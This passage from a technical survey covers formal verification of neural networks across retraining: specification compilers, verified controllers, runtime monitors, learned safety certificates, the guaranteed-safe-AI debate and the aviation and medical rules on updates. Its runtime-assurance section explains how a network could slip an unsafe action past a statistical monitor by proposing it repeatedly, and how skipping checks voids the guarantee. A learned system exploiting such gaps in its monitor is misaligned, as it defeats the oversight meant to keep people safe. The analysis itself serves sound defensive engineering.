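The format also doesn't let an engineer introduce a quantity such as d that isn't a network input. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that does the translation. The engineer writes the requirement in metres and supplies the rescaling formula. The compiler then solves the equation for d and substitutes d = 60,000x + 20,000. The standard way to solve such equations takes roughly n³ steps for n inputs, or about 480 million for a 784-pixel image of a digit. On the specifications tested, the new compiler's running time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs.

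The compiler can still handle only rescaling formulas that it can invert. It also can't accept specifications that freely mix "for every" and "there exists", because verifiers only search for a single counterexample. For example, an engineer couldn't require that for every closing speed there exists a distance beyond which the advice is always "clear of conflict".

### Specifications need upkeep too

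Retraining can change what a specification means without anyone editing it. Suppose the new training data includes more distant aircraft, and the team updates the rescaling formula to

x = (d − 25,000) / 80,000.

The old condition x > 0.5 now means d > 65,000. A verifier may still prove the property, but the proof no longer covers intruders between 50,000 and 65,000 metres away. The condition should now be x > 0.3125. A specification written in metres avoids this mistake, provided the compiler gets the new constants.

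The set of labels can change as well. One competition benchmark uses networks that recognise 43 classes of German traffic signs. Its designers also tested the networks on pictures of Belgian and Chinese signs. 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones had a German counterpart, so they renumbered those and dropped the rest. The largest network was 96% accurate on German signs, 88% on Belgian ones and 82% on Chinese ones.

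A team that wanted to use the network in Belgium would have to add 39 classes. The old robustness specification requires the correct class to score higher than only the other 42 original classes, so a new class could score highest without violating it. VNN-LIB 2.0 can catch this error because a specification declares the number of outputs, and the new network has 82 instead of 43. But if a team reassigns class 14 to a different sign, the number of outputs stays the same and a type check will not detect the change.

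Activation patterns are even more closely tied to a particular set of weights. In the two-unit network, "first unit active, second unit inactive" covers inputs up to 1. If retraining changes the second bias to −1.2, the same pattern covers inputs up to 1.2. In a network with thousands of units, a pattern that matched most pictures of a digit before retraining may match far fewer afterward, or different ones. The team can extract new patterns automatically, but each network would then have its own specification, and the team would have no fixed standard for checking them all.

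Software teams face changing requirements too, as the seL4 and CertiGC examples showed. But a programmer who changes a program's behaviour usually does so on purpose, while a team that retrains a network on last month's data may not know which behaviour the new data will change.

### Partial specifications can be enough

The contrast with software is easy to exaggerate. The practitioners quoted earlier also had trouble working out what to prove, and the seL4 team changed its specifications hundreds of times during the proof. Software proofs also often cover only part of a program's behaviour. Proving that a program never reads outside its own memory is useful even if nobody specifies what else it should do. Similarly, it is useful to know that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, even though it could still make many other mistakes.

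A partial property of a network can be enough to prove a complete property of the system around it. Cordeiro and colleagues divide such a proof into three steps. First, a verifier proves a property of the network. Second, someone shows that this property implies another, stated in the terms of the real problem. Third, someone shows that the whole program works as long as its learned part has this second property.

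Suppose, for example, a network verifier proves that a learned database index always predicts an item's position to within 100 places. Ordinary code can then search 100 places on either side of the prediction, and a tool such as Dafny can prove that the search always finds the item. Nobody needs to specify the exact prediction. After retraining, the network verifier only has to check the error limit again. If the limit still holds, the Dafny proof remains valid, because the limit works like a method's contract.

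This works because the surrounding code can correct a slightly wrong prediction. A small error limit on a pedestrian detector's output wouldn't help in the same way, because code that receives "no pedestrian" has no nearby answers to search. So how many inputs a specification covers matters less than whether the property supports a conclusion that somebody needs.

### Networks written from a full specification

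At the opposite extreme, a network's complete rule is known. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built without training. A language model reads a rule in plain language, such as how to calculate the check digit of a card number, and writes a short Python program that sets every weight.

The team then tried to prove that each network gives the exact answer on every input in a stated range. Twelve of the first 15 networks passed, each within about a minute. The check-digit network is correct for all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit strings. The proof covers them all in about a tenth of a second by processing the digits in order and tracking the 145 states the calculation can reach.

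These proofs also cover rounding. The weights are mostly small integers or short binary fractions, so the sums stay small enough for 32-bit numbers to represent exactly, whatever the order of addition. The ordinary networks in earlier sections lack this structure because training doesn't select for weights that are easy to check.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave a language model 30 new specifications. On the first attempt, it wrote provably exact networks for 25 of them. The other five networks calculated taxes and were within 11 cents at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million. Training did much worse on some of the same rules. After more than 10 million examples, trained networks were no better than chance at telling valid card numbers from invalid ones. Networks that had learned the days of the week for 1900 to 2099 got at most 15.4% of dates in other centuries right, compared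 with 14.3% for guessing.

The proofs are useful only if the specification is right. One of the original networks calculated the day of the week with a starting constant of 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day. The check found this because it compared the network's results with a correct calendar. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that an outdated tax schedule would pass just as easily as a current one. When the tax law changes, someone has to update the specification, although writing and checking a new network should then be quick.

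The comparison supports the argument that trained networks usually lack a full specification, because a team that has one may not need to train a network, or use one at all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. They recommend written networks where a network is required anyway, for example on specialised hardware or inside a model that mixes exact and learned parts.

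### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same problem is central to a wider dispute about whether formal proofs could make powerful AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

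With a world model, people could specify that a car must not collide with a pedestrian, which is easier than specifying what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. But the model then has to describe how streets, people and cameras behave, so much of the difficulty moves into the model.

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof is always about a model and never directly about the physical world, and that nobody has models of things like biology or human behaviour that are precise enough to support strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a model. They and Dickson disagree about how good the models can become and how much a guarantee from an imperfect model is worth.

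A model can be useful without predicting everything. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a specification limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and wants models to represent their own uncertainty. For a power grid, where engineers understand the physics well, such a limit might be informative. For a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, a model that represented its uncertainty accurately might be so uncertain that the limit would be nearly useless.

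Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to demonstrate mathematical safety guarantees for advanced AI in real applications, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 it had cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools that help AI agents produce verified software, designs and models. Cybersecurity became the first area of application.

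ARIA's reasons differed from Dickson's. In an interview published in November by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he expected many of the AI capabilities the strand was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme still intends to verify systems that contain neural networks, including controllers. But Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable, and favours training a second network to provide evidence that is easier to check.

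AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as the 4,257 Iris lemmas showed, which supports the optimists on one of the approach's three parts. It doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because proving theorems faster doesn't show whether the model matches the world. Ammann similarly argues that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them, and another part studies how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

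Starting with cybersecurity also postpones the hardest modelling problems, because software can be described much more precisely than a street or a hospital. One of Ammann's open questions is how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

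## Can a learned controller be made safe without proving the network again?

The safety requirements for a controller are often easy to state, whereas nobody can describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels. For example, a car must keep its distance, a robot arm must stay clear of a wall, and a pendulum must return to its balance point. These requirements concern how a physical system behaves over time, so a proof also needs a model of that system.

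The most direct proof follows the system step by step. A closed-loop verifier computes every state the system could be in after one control decision, passes those states through the network again, and repeats. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step. If each step makes the bounds 5% wider than necessary, they are about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues note that such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps (*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, 2026). After retraining, the whole calculation has to start again.

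A typical network has no loops, but a controller runs in a loop of reading the state and acting on it. A proof that covers any number of steps therefore needs an invariant, as a proof about a program loop does. The table lists three designs that use an invariant and what each requires after a change.

| Design | After retraining | After a change to the physical system or its sensors |
|---|---|---|
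| Prove once which actions are safe | Verify that the new network chooses only those actions | Update the model, sometimes prove it safe again, and verify the network again |
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | No new safety proof | Update the monitor and fallback, and sometimes prove them safe again |
| Learned certificate | Verify the certificate with the new controller, and retrain it if that fails | The same, with an updated model |

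### Proving once which actions are safe

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separate the proof about the physical system from the proof about the network. Their main example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which it is closing, B the strongest braking, and T the longest time between two decisions. Stopping the approach takes a distance of v²/(2B), so the invariant is

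p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

The car may always brake fully. It may hold its speed only if that leaves enough room to brake T seconds later:

p − vT > v²/(2B).

A similar condition covers other accelerations. Teuber and colleagues used the prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car that follows these rules never hits the car in front, however long the trip. This is deductive verification, and the proof doesn't involve a network. A method called ModelPlex then turns the rules into a formula, and a network verifier has to prove that whenever the invariant holds, the network's action satisfies the formula.

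The formula contains squares, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool called N³V. It replaces the squared terms with straight-line approximations, passes the resulting problems to an existing verifier, and uses an SMT solver to discard false alarms. Teuber and colleagues analyse the physical system only once and reuse the formula after retraining.

The test network had four layers of 64 ReLUs. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes in simulation. Further training started about 13% of the practice runs in the regions where N³V had found counterexamples. After two rounds, N³V could prove the network safe except at gaps of less than 0.08 units, where the car would need an emergency brake as a backup. The proof took between 70 and 277 seconds, depending on the approximation. Another tool, a closed-loop verifier, took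 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states. Three other closed-loop tools gave no answer.

A second case study reused an existing proof about collision avoidance between aircraft. The networks have 270 ReLUs each and advise a pilot to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each kind of previous advice, against an intruder in level flight. They proved two safe in about 20 minutes each, leaving out the advice "clear of conflict". The other six were unsafe. One reversed an earlier instruction to climb, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

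Listing all the counterexamples took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, but the first one always appeared within 1.4 hours. A nightly check that stopped at the first counterexample would have taken about four hours for all eight networks on one computer. Checking a corrected set of networks could take longer, because the verifier would have to finish every search. The eight networks were also the largest the team had verified.

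Testing can miss such failures. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Only certain sequences of gusts exposed them, and the random winds used for testing were very unlikely to produce those sequences.

#### Connecting the two proofs

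Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) present Vehicle, a tool that connects network verifiers to proof assistants. They name retraining as one obstacle to connecting them, because a proof assistant's copy of a network can easily fall behind the deployed one. Vehicle therefore keeps the network in a single file outside the proof assistant. An engineer writes the required property once, and Vehicle sends it to a network verifier and stores the result. The proof assistant then treats the network as an unknown function with that property.

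Vehicle also records a fingerprint of the network file. Retraining changes the fingerprint, so the stored result no longer applies and the verifier has to run again. This prevents the silent failure described earlier, in which a verified program calls a network that somebody has since retrained.

Their example is a car in a crosswind on a road that extends 3 units to either side of its centre. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network f receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in velocity. The proof needs only one fact about it:

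if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

In other words, the network's output must differ from the simple rule y − 2x by less than 1.25. The equations of motion then limit the car's next distance from the centre to the sum of four terms: the change in the wind (1), twice the latest sensor error (0.5), the previous sensor error (0.25) and the network's departure from the rule (less than 1.25). The total is less than 3, so the car stays on the road, and the same argument applies at the next step. Any retrained network with this property can replace the old one without changing the rest of the proof. The network has over 20,000 nodes, which the team admits is far more than such a simple task needs.

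By 2026 Vehicle worked with four proof assistants, and the team had used it to verify a controller for drug doses. They proved in about 1,200 lines of Rocq that a patient's drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the controller gives. The proof depends on the network keeping the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose within the limit, and on each dose coming after the previous one has peaked.

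The Rocq proof holds for any positive rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, as long as the two rates are not equal. Changing the rates to fit another patient therefore requires a new network check but no new Rocq proof. The proof still assumes that the network verifier's answer is correct, although Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect Vehicle to verifiers that produce checkable proofs.

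### A monitor that watches the network

The formula from ModelPlex can also check each action while the system runs (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*). If the network proposes an action that fails the check, a simple fallback controller takes over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to test new controllers and to update running systems safely, so it is well suited to networks that change often.

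Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s, can brake at b = 5 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it holds its speed, it covers another 2 metres before the next decision. The monitor therefore brakes unless the gap exceeds 42 metres. Other actions change both the distance covered and the speed at the next decision, so they have different limits:

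| Action the network proposes | Gap it requires | Allowed at 42.5 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 42.8 m | no |
| Hold speed | 42.0 m | yes |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 41.2 m | yes |
| Brake fully | 40.0 m | yes |

If the network's output at 42.5 metres is to accelerate, the car brakes fully, even if holding speed ranked second. Shielding is less disruptive. Many networks give a probability for every possible action, and a shield selects the most probable one that passes the check. In this case the car would hold its speed.

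Neither check depends on the weights, so a team can retrain the network as often as it likes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is justified in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The monitor must determine a whole set of safe actions, the network must be unable to bypass the monitor, and the fallback must be safe whenever it takes over. Under these conditions, the limit on the probability of an accident is the same for every network, including one designed to cause accidents.

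These conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose a monitor uses a statistical test that wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the network may propose another action after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, it is about 92%. The braking formula doesn't have this problem because its result isn't random, so repeated attempts can't get an unsafe action accepted. Skipping the check when the network's confidence score is high would also void the guarantee, because retraining could produce a high score for any action.

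Retraining can still make the system worse. If the new network often proposes unsafe actions, the fallback will keep taking over, and the car will be safe but unpleasant or useless. Before deploying a new version, a team should measure how often the monitor intervenes.

A cautious fallback has a similar effect. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a Simplex system can let its network operate only within the region where the fallback is known to be safe. They also note that safety filters, which adjust unsafe actions instead of switching controllers, can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth corrections.

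Some systems have no obvious fallback. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Prebet and colleagues give this as one reason to verify the network in advance.

### A certificate that is learned too

In the designs above, a person has to find the invariant. A learned certificate replaces that invariant with a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. Two kinds of learned certificate are common.

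A Lyapunov function shows that a system returns to its balance point. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions. V must be zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else in the region, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) < V(current state).

A barrier function V, or a similar safety certificate, shows that the system never enters a forbidden state. The states with V ≤ 0 form the safe region, which must contain no forbidden states. If the current state is in this region, the next one must be too, so V ≤ 0 is an invariant.

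Both kinds of condition involve the controller, because it determines the next state. Suppose a controller halves the distance x from the balance point at every step. Then V(x) = x² is a valid Lyapunov function, because (x/2)² = 0.25x² is less than x². If retraining makes the next state 0.8x, V is still a valid certificate, since 0.64x² is also less than x². If the next state becomes −1.2x, V rises to 1.44x² and the check fails. No other certificate would work either, because the controller has become unstable. With several state variables, however, a retrained controller can be safe even if the old certificate fails, so it makes sense to check the old certificate first and train a new one only if that check fails.

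Training usually alternates with verification. A learner adjusts V to meet the conditions on sample states, a verifier searches for a counterexample, and the learner trains on any it finds. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to verify the controller, the certificate and the model of the physical system together as one large function. The verifier can process tens of thousands of pieces of the state space at once on a graphics card.

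The nine control tasks that Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition come from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The table shows six of them. The last column gives the share of safe states that the certificate covers, estimated from simulated runs of 100 steps.

| Task | State variables | Training on counterexamples | Final verification | Safe states recognised |
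|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Keeping a car in its lane | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

Even the slowest task took less than 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, not counting the initial training, so a team could run it every night. But the certificates had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and the times depended heavily on how they were trained. Without a technique that reduces the number of linear pieces in the networks, the quadrotor task exceeded the two-hour limit.

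The certificates for the cart and the robot arm left out about 60% of the safe states. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe region, because excluding a state is an easy way to satisfy the conditions. Without a correction for this, the cart's certificate covered only 1.4% of its safe states. Yang and colleagues warn that the region can disappear and that the search may fail even when a valid certificate exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that the retrained controller is unsafe.

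Skipping the verification is risky. Other researchers had used an unverified certificate on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this certificate rated as safe, but when they simulated the robot from that state, it broke its safety limit. Their verified certificate rejected the state.

Recent work tries to make verification easier or unnecessary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains with bounds over whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid once training succeeds and needs no separate verification. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the balance point, which leaves fewer conditions to check. The paper leaves systems with more state variables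 to future work. Disturbances such as wind make the problem harder, because V must then fall whatever the disturbance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls both training and verification "significantly more demanding" in this case.

A team can also avoid retraining the certificate by combining it with a monitor. Yang and colleagues suggest letting an unverified network act only if the next state will still have V ≤ 0, and otherwise switching to the controller for which they verified the certificate. As in the Simplex design, the team can then retrain the unverified network freely without changing the certificate or its controller.

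### The model and sensors need maintenance

All three designs rely on a model of the physical system. In the braking example, suppose rain halves the braking rate to 2.5 m/s² but the monitor still uses 5. The monitor lets the car hold its speed until the gap is 42 metres, and the car starts to brake with 40 metres left. The car needs 80 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The monitor worked as proved, and checking the network again would not reveal the wrong braking rate.

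The team could assume the lower rate all year, but then the car would have to keep 82 metres away even on a dry road. With cautious assumptions, the model needs changing less often, but more actions that are safe get ruled out.

Some changes to the model don't require a new proof of the rules. Prebet and colleagues proved their rules for any braking rate and reaction time within the model's stated constraints. A new braking rate therefore only requires new numbers in the monitor, or another run of the network verifier if the team uses no monitor.

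Other changes require a new proof. The cruise-control example assumes that the car in front never brakes, so when both cars travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the rules allow almost any gap. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind reacts 0.1 seconds later and can brake at only 5 m/s², the front car stops in about 56 metres and the other in 93. The gap must then be at least 37 metres. The model used by Prebet and colleagues lets the other car brake and accelerate, which makes the rules more complicated. Somebody had to derive those rules and prove them safe, just as the seL4 and CertiGC teams had to work out new invariants when their specifications changed.

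The team must also keep the model consistent with the simulator used for training. Prebet and colleagues analysed two networks trained in a highway simulator and found that the simulator didn't match the specification they had received. A network can learn behaviour that works in such a simulator but is unsafe according to the model. The researchers call this the "model2sim" gap and consider it an important obstacle to safe neural controllers.

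Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. For tasks with nonlinear physics, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the equations of motion, because the networks were easier to verify. The certificates are valid for these imitations, which the team acknowledges differ from real robots. If engineers retrain such a model on new measurements, they have to verify the certificate again even if the controller hasn't changed. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for learning barrier functions together with controllers assume full knowledge of the system.

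#### When the sensors are learned as well

A monitor also needs the gap and the speed, which in many cars a neural network estimates from camera images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that a controller proved safe assuming perfect perception is no longer guaranteed to be safe once a network provides its observations.

The usual remedy is to assume a limit on the estimate's error. If the estimated gap can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the monitor in the braking example should require a reading of more than 43 metres instead of 42. If the team then retrains the perception network and the error grows to 4 metres, a reading of 43.5 metres still passes, but the true gap could be 39.5 metres, too short for the car to stop. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the controller and the monitor haven't changed.

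*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a safety filter for systems with learned perception and suggests determining the error limit by calibration after training. The team would then have to recalibrate whenever it retrains the perception network. The result will usually be a statistical guarantee, which covers only conditions like those in the calibration data.

The crosswind proof also depends on the limit on sensor error. If that limit rises from 0.25 to 0.3, the two sensor terms add up to 0.9 instead of 0.75. To keep the total below 3, the network must then differ from the simple rule by less than 1.1 instead of 1.25, and the check must cover slightly larger readings. The old network might fail this stricter check, so a worse sensor could force the team to retrain the controller.

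A monitor can't make up for information missing from the sensor readings. Suppose that in fog the sensors give the same readings whether the obstacle is 41 or 45 metres away, and that holding speed is safe at 45 metres but not at 41. Wan and colleagues prove that a monitor that lets the car hold speed at most 1% of the time at 41 metres can let it do so at most 1% of the time at 45 metres too. A safe car therefore has to brake unnecessarily in fog, unless the team can show in advance that the closer case won't occur.

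ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks whether the environment behaves as the model predicts. It could reveal weak brakes, but perhaps only when the car first uses them, which would be too late at 20 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle.

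## Does anyone require a new proof after each retraining?

A team can verify a small controller every night for about a dollar of machine time, but people still have to write the specification and deal with failures. Ten of the 29 practitioners interviewed by Brugger and colleagues said verification may cost more than it is worth. A regulator could require a proof for every new version anyway, but none of the main rules for aircraft, medical devices, cars or high-risk AI in the European Union appears to do so. Several do call for new evidence after retraining, which can include a proof.

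### What aviation authorities want to see again

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper lists objectives that a manufacturer should expect to meet before EASA approves a learned component. It is preparatory guidance, not law, and it covers only networks that are "frozen" at approval, which excludes those that keep learning in flight. A team can still retrain a network on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

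The paper also sets out which objectives a team must meet again after a change. In the table, 15 objectives cover training and checking the network, and 11 cover turning it into the version that runs on the aircraft.

| Change | Objectives for the data | Training and checking (of 15) | Deployed version (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a related task | nearly all | 15 | 11 |
| Same function at another airport | nearly all | 12 | 10 |
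| Newer version of the training software | final review only | 15 | 11 |
| New hardware on the aircraft | final review only | 0 | 11 |

The team can reuse its earlier evidence for the other objectives. Retraining on newer data for the same task at the same airport isn't one of the listed changes, but it produces a new network, so it would presumably require most of the same checks.

Formal methods are one way to meet some of these objectives. EASA calls them "promising" for robustness in adverse conditions but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs about small regions around particular inputs. It comes closer to requiring them when engineers convert a trained network to another format or optimise it for the aircraft's hardware, as they often do. Engineers have to show that these changes preserve the network's properties, and EASA expects "specific verification methods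 (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary. Fine-tuning triggers this objective again too, so the strongest demand for a repeated formal check concerns the network's conversion rather than its behaviour in the world.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from tests. A team also has to estimate the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error in use. One bound that EASA gives for this gap is

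gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how complicated a function this type of network can represent. Suppose d is 13,000, roughly the number of weights and biases in one ACAS Xu network. With a million examples and δ = 1%, the bound is 26 percentage points, which is useless for a safety case. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. A bound from separate test data doesn't depend on the size of the network. By the formula used earlier for safe weight sets, 10,000 test examples give a margin of 1.5 points at the same confidence.

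But a team can't always reuse its test data. EASA warns that if a team changes the data or the training settings after a disappointing test, it may need a new, independent test set. A team that retrains every month could therefore need a steady supply of labelled examples. Proving that ACAS Xu never gives certain advice anywhere in a region doesn't have this problem, because the team can check the same property on any number of networks. Local robustness checks partly share the problem. EASA suggests adding the counterexamples that a verifier finds to the training data, but the network may then become robust around those examples and remain fragile elsewhere.

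A draft industry standard, SAE ARP6983 (EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe), takes a similar approach. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, outlines its process as it then stood. Developers show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour, then that the deployed version preserves the trained network's properties. Cofer's outline doesn't cover retraining, but it explains why the usual evidence for aviation software doesn't work for neural networks. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise and trace each part of the code to a requirement. With a network, 100% coverage is too easy to reach, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

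### Where a proof would count

Aviation authorities grade components by what could happen if they fail, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, suggests starting with two kinds of network. For level D networks, he would treat the network as a black box and rely mainly on tests. For simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, he would go up to level A, provided that the developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour. They could do this with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. He thinks complex networks, such as image processors, can't yet meet the requirements.

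In Issue 02, however, EASA said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. This excluded networks from the applications where a proof would be most useful, and tests may be enough in the least critical ones. That leaves rather little demand for proofs, at least until EASA relaxes the limit, which it planned to revisit as it gained experience.

The rules are still changing. EASA (2026) says it proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not responded to public comments on the specifications in September, and a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation.

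For the same conference, EASA listed questions that authorities could ask applicants. They cover the choice of data, tests in normal and abnormal conditions, and how operators will detect "data drift" after deployment. None of them mentions formal proof. EASA also proposed that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone independently verifies all its output. This could favour AI agents that write proofs, since a separate checker can verify their proofs.

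Paul, Prince and colleagues explore a broader kind of safety argument in a 2026 report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. They examine a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. They organise the case for its safety around "Overarching Properties", which describe what a developer has to establish and allow different kinds of evidence, of which a proof could be one.

### What happened when companies tried it

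EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. Their test case was a lifetime estimator for mechanical bearings, which Collins also turned into the competition benchmark described earlier. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error wouldn't directly affect the control of a flight. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal and statistical methods helped check the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can support several certification objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks.

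Collins engineers Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the proofs in more detail in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They formalised two main requirements, monotonicity and stability. Stability here means that a small disturbance in the sensor readings changes the estimate only a little.

Both requirements should hold for all realistic inputs, but proving this directly was too hard, so Kirov and colleagues proved local versions around the points in their test data. They combined bounds on the network's output with simulations that searched for counterexamples. They did not establish how closely the local results approximate the global requirement, leaving that for later work. A retrained network would need new proofs at all those points, and the same question would remain open.

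EASA's summary of ForMuLA gives no figures for hours or cost, so the study shows that such proofs are possible but not whether they were worth the time and money.

Trials at Boeing give a better idea of the benefit. Cofer describes using the verifier Marabou with two colleagues on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also discovered that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. In an earlier trial, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied another verifier, Venus, to two Boeing networks. It either established conditions under which the systems are safe or produced counterexamples. A company might well pay to find such faults before release even if no authority asked for a proof.

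Later work at Collins targets the kind of network that Cofer considered the best candidate for high criticality. Clavière's method, for networks with a few bounded inputs, repeatedly divides the input space and uses formal verification to give a mathematical rather than statistical guarantee on the generalisation error bound. EASA's follow-up research also included harder cases. Its three examples were collision avoidance for drones, speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection during maintenance.

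### Agreeing on the updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers release retrained models without a new submission each time, provided the updates follow a predetermined change control plan that the agency has authorised. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Significant changes outside the plan still need a new submission. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The evidence for an update is mainly its performance in tests agreed in advance, and the FDA doesn't require a formal proof.

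Under Recital 128 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system similarly counts as new, and needs a new conformity assessment, whenever a change may affect its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them beforehand and included them in the original assessment. The Act requires testing and documentation but no mathematical proof. Still, a safe weight set would be an unusually precise way to describe permitted changes.

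It isn't yet clear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on this, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE. EU lawmakers have also postponed compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. For general-purpose models, the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has explored measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed to help decide whether it is legally a new model.

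For road vehicles, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800. Fink, a researcher at CERN, lists it among several documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. A recommendation may not change much in practice, as Scania's experience with the older standard ISO 26262 showed.

### One approval or thirty-six?

A rough calculation shows how these release patterns affect the cost of a guarantee. Suppose a company uses the large image classifier from the earlier estimate for three years, with each full verification run costing $1,055 and engineers costing $100 an hour. Assume that the first specification and approval take 1,000 hours and that writing a change plan takes another 200. Each later version then takes 16 hours to review under the plan, compared with 250 hours for a separate approval without one. These hours are illustrative, since none of the trials above provides measured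 figures.

| | Frozen for three years | Retrained monthly under a plan | Retrained monthly, approved each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions verified | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| First approval | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Change plan | none | $20,000 | none |
| Work on 35 later versions | none | $56,000 | $875,000 |
| Verifier runs | $1,055 | $37,980 | $37,980 |
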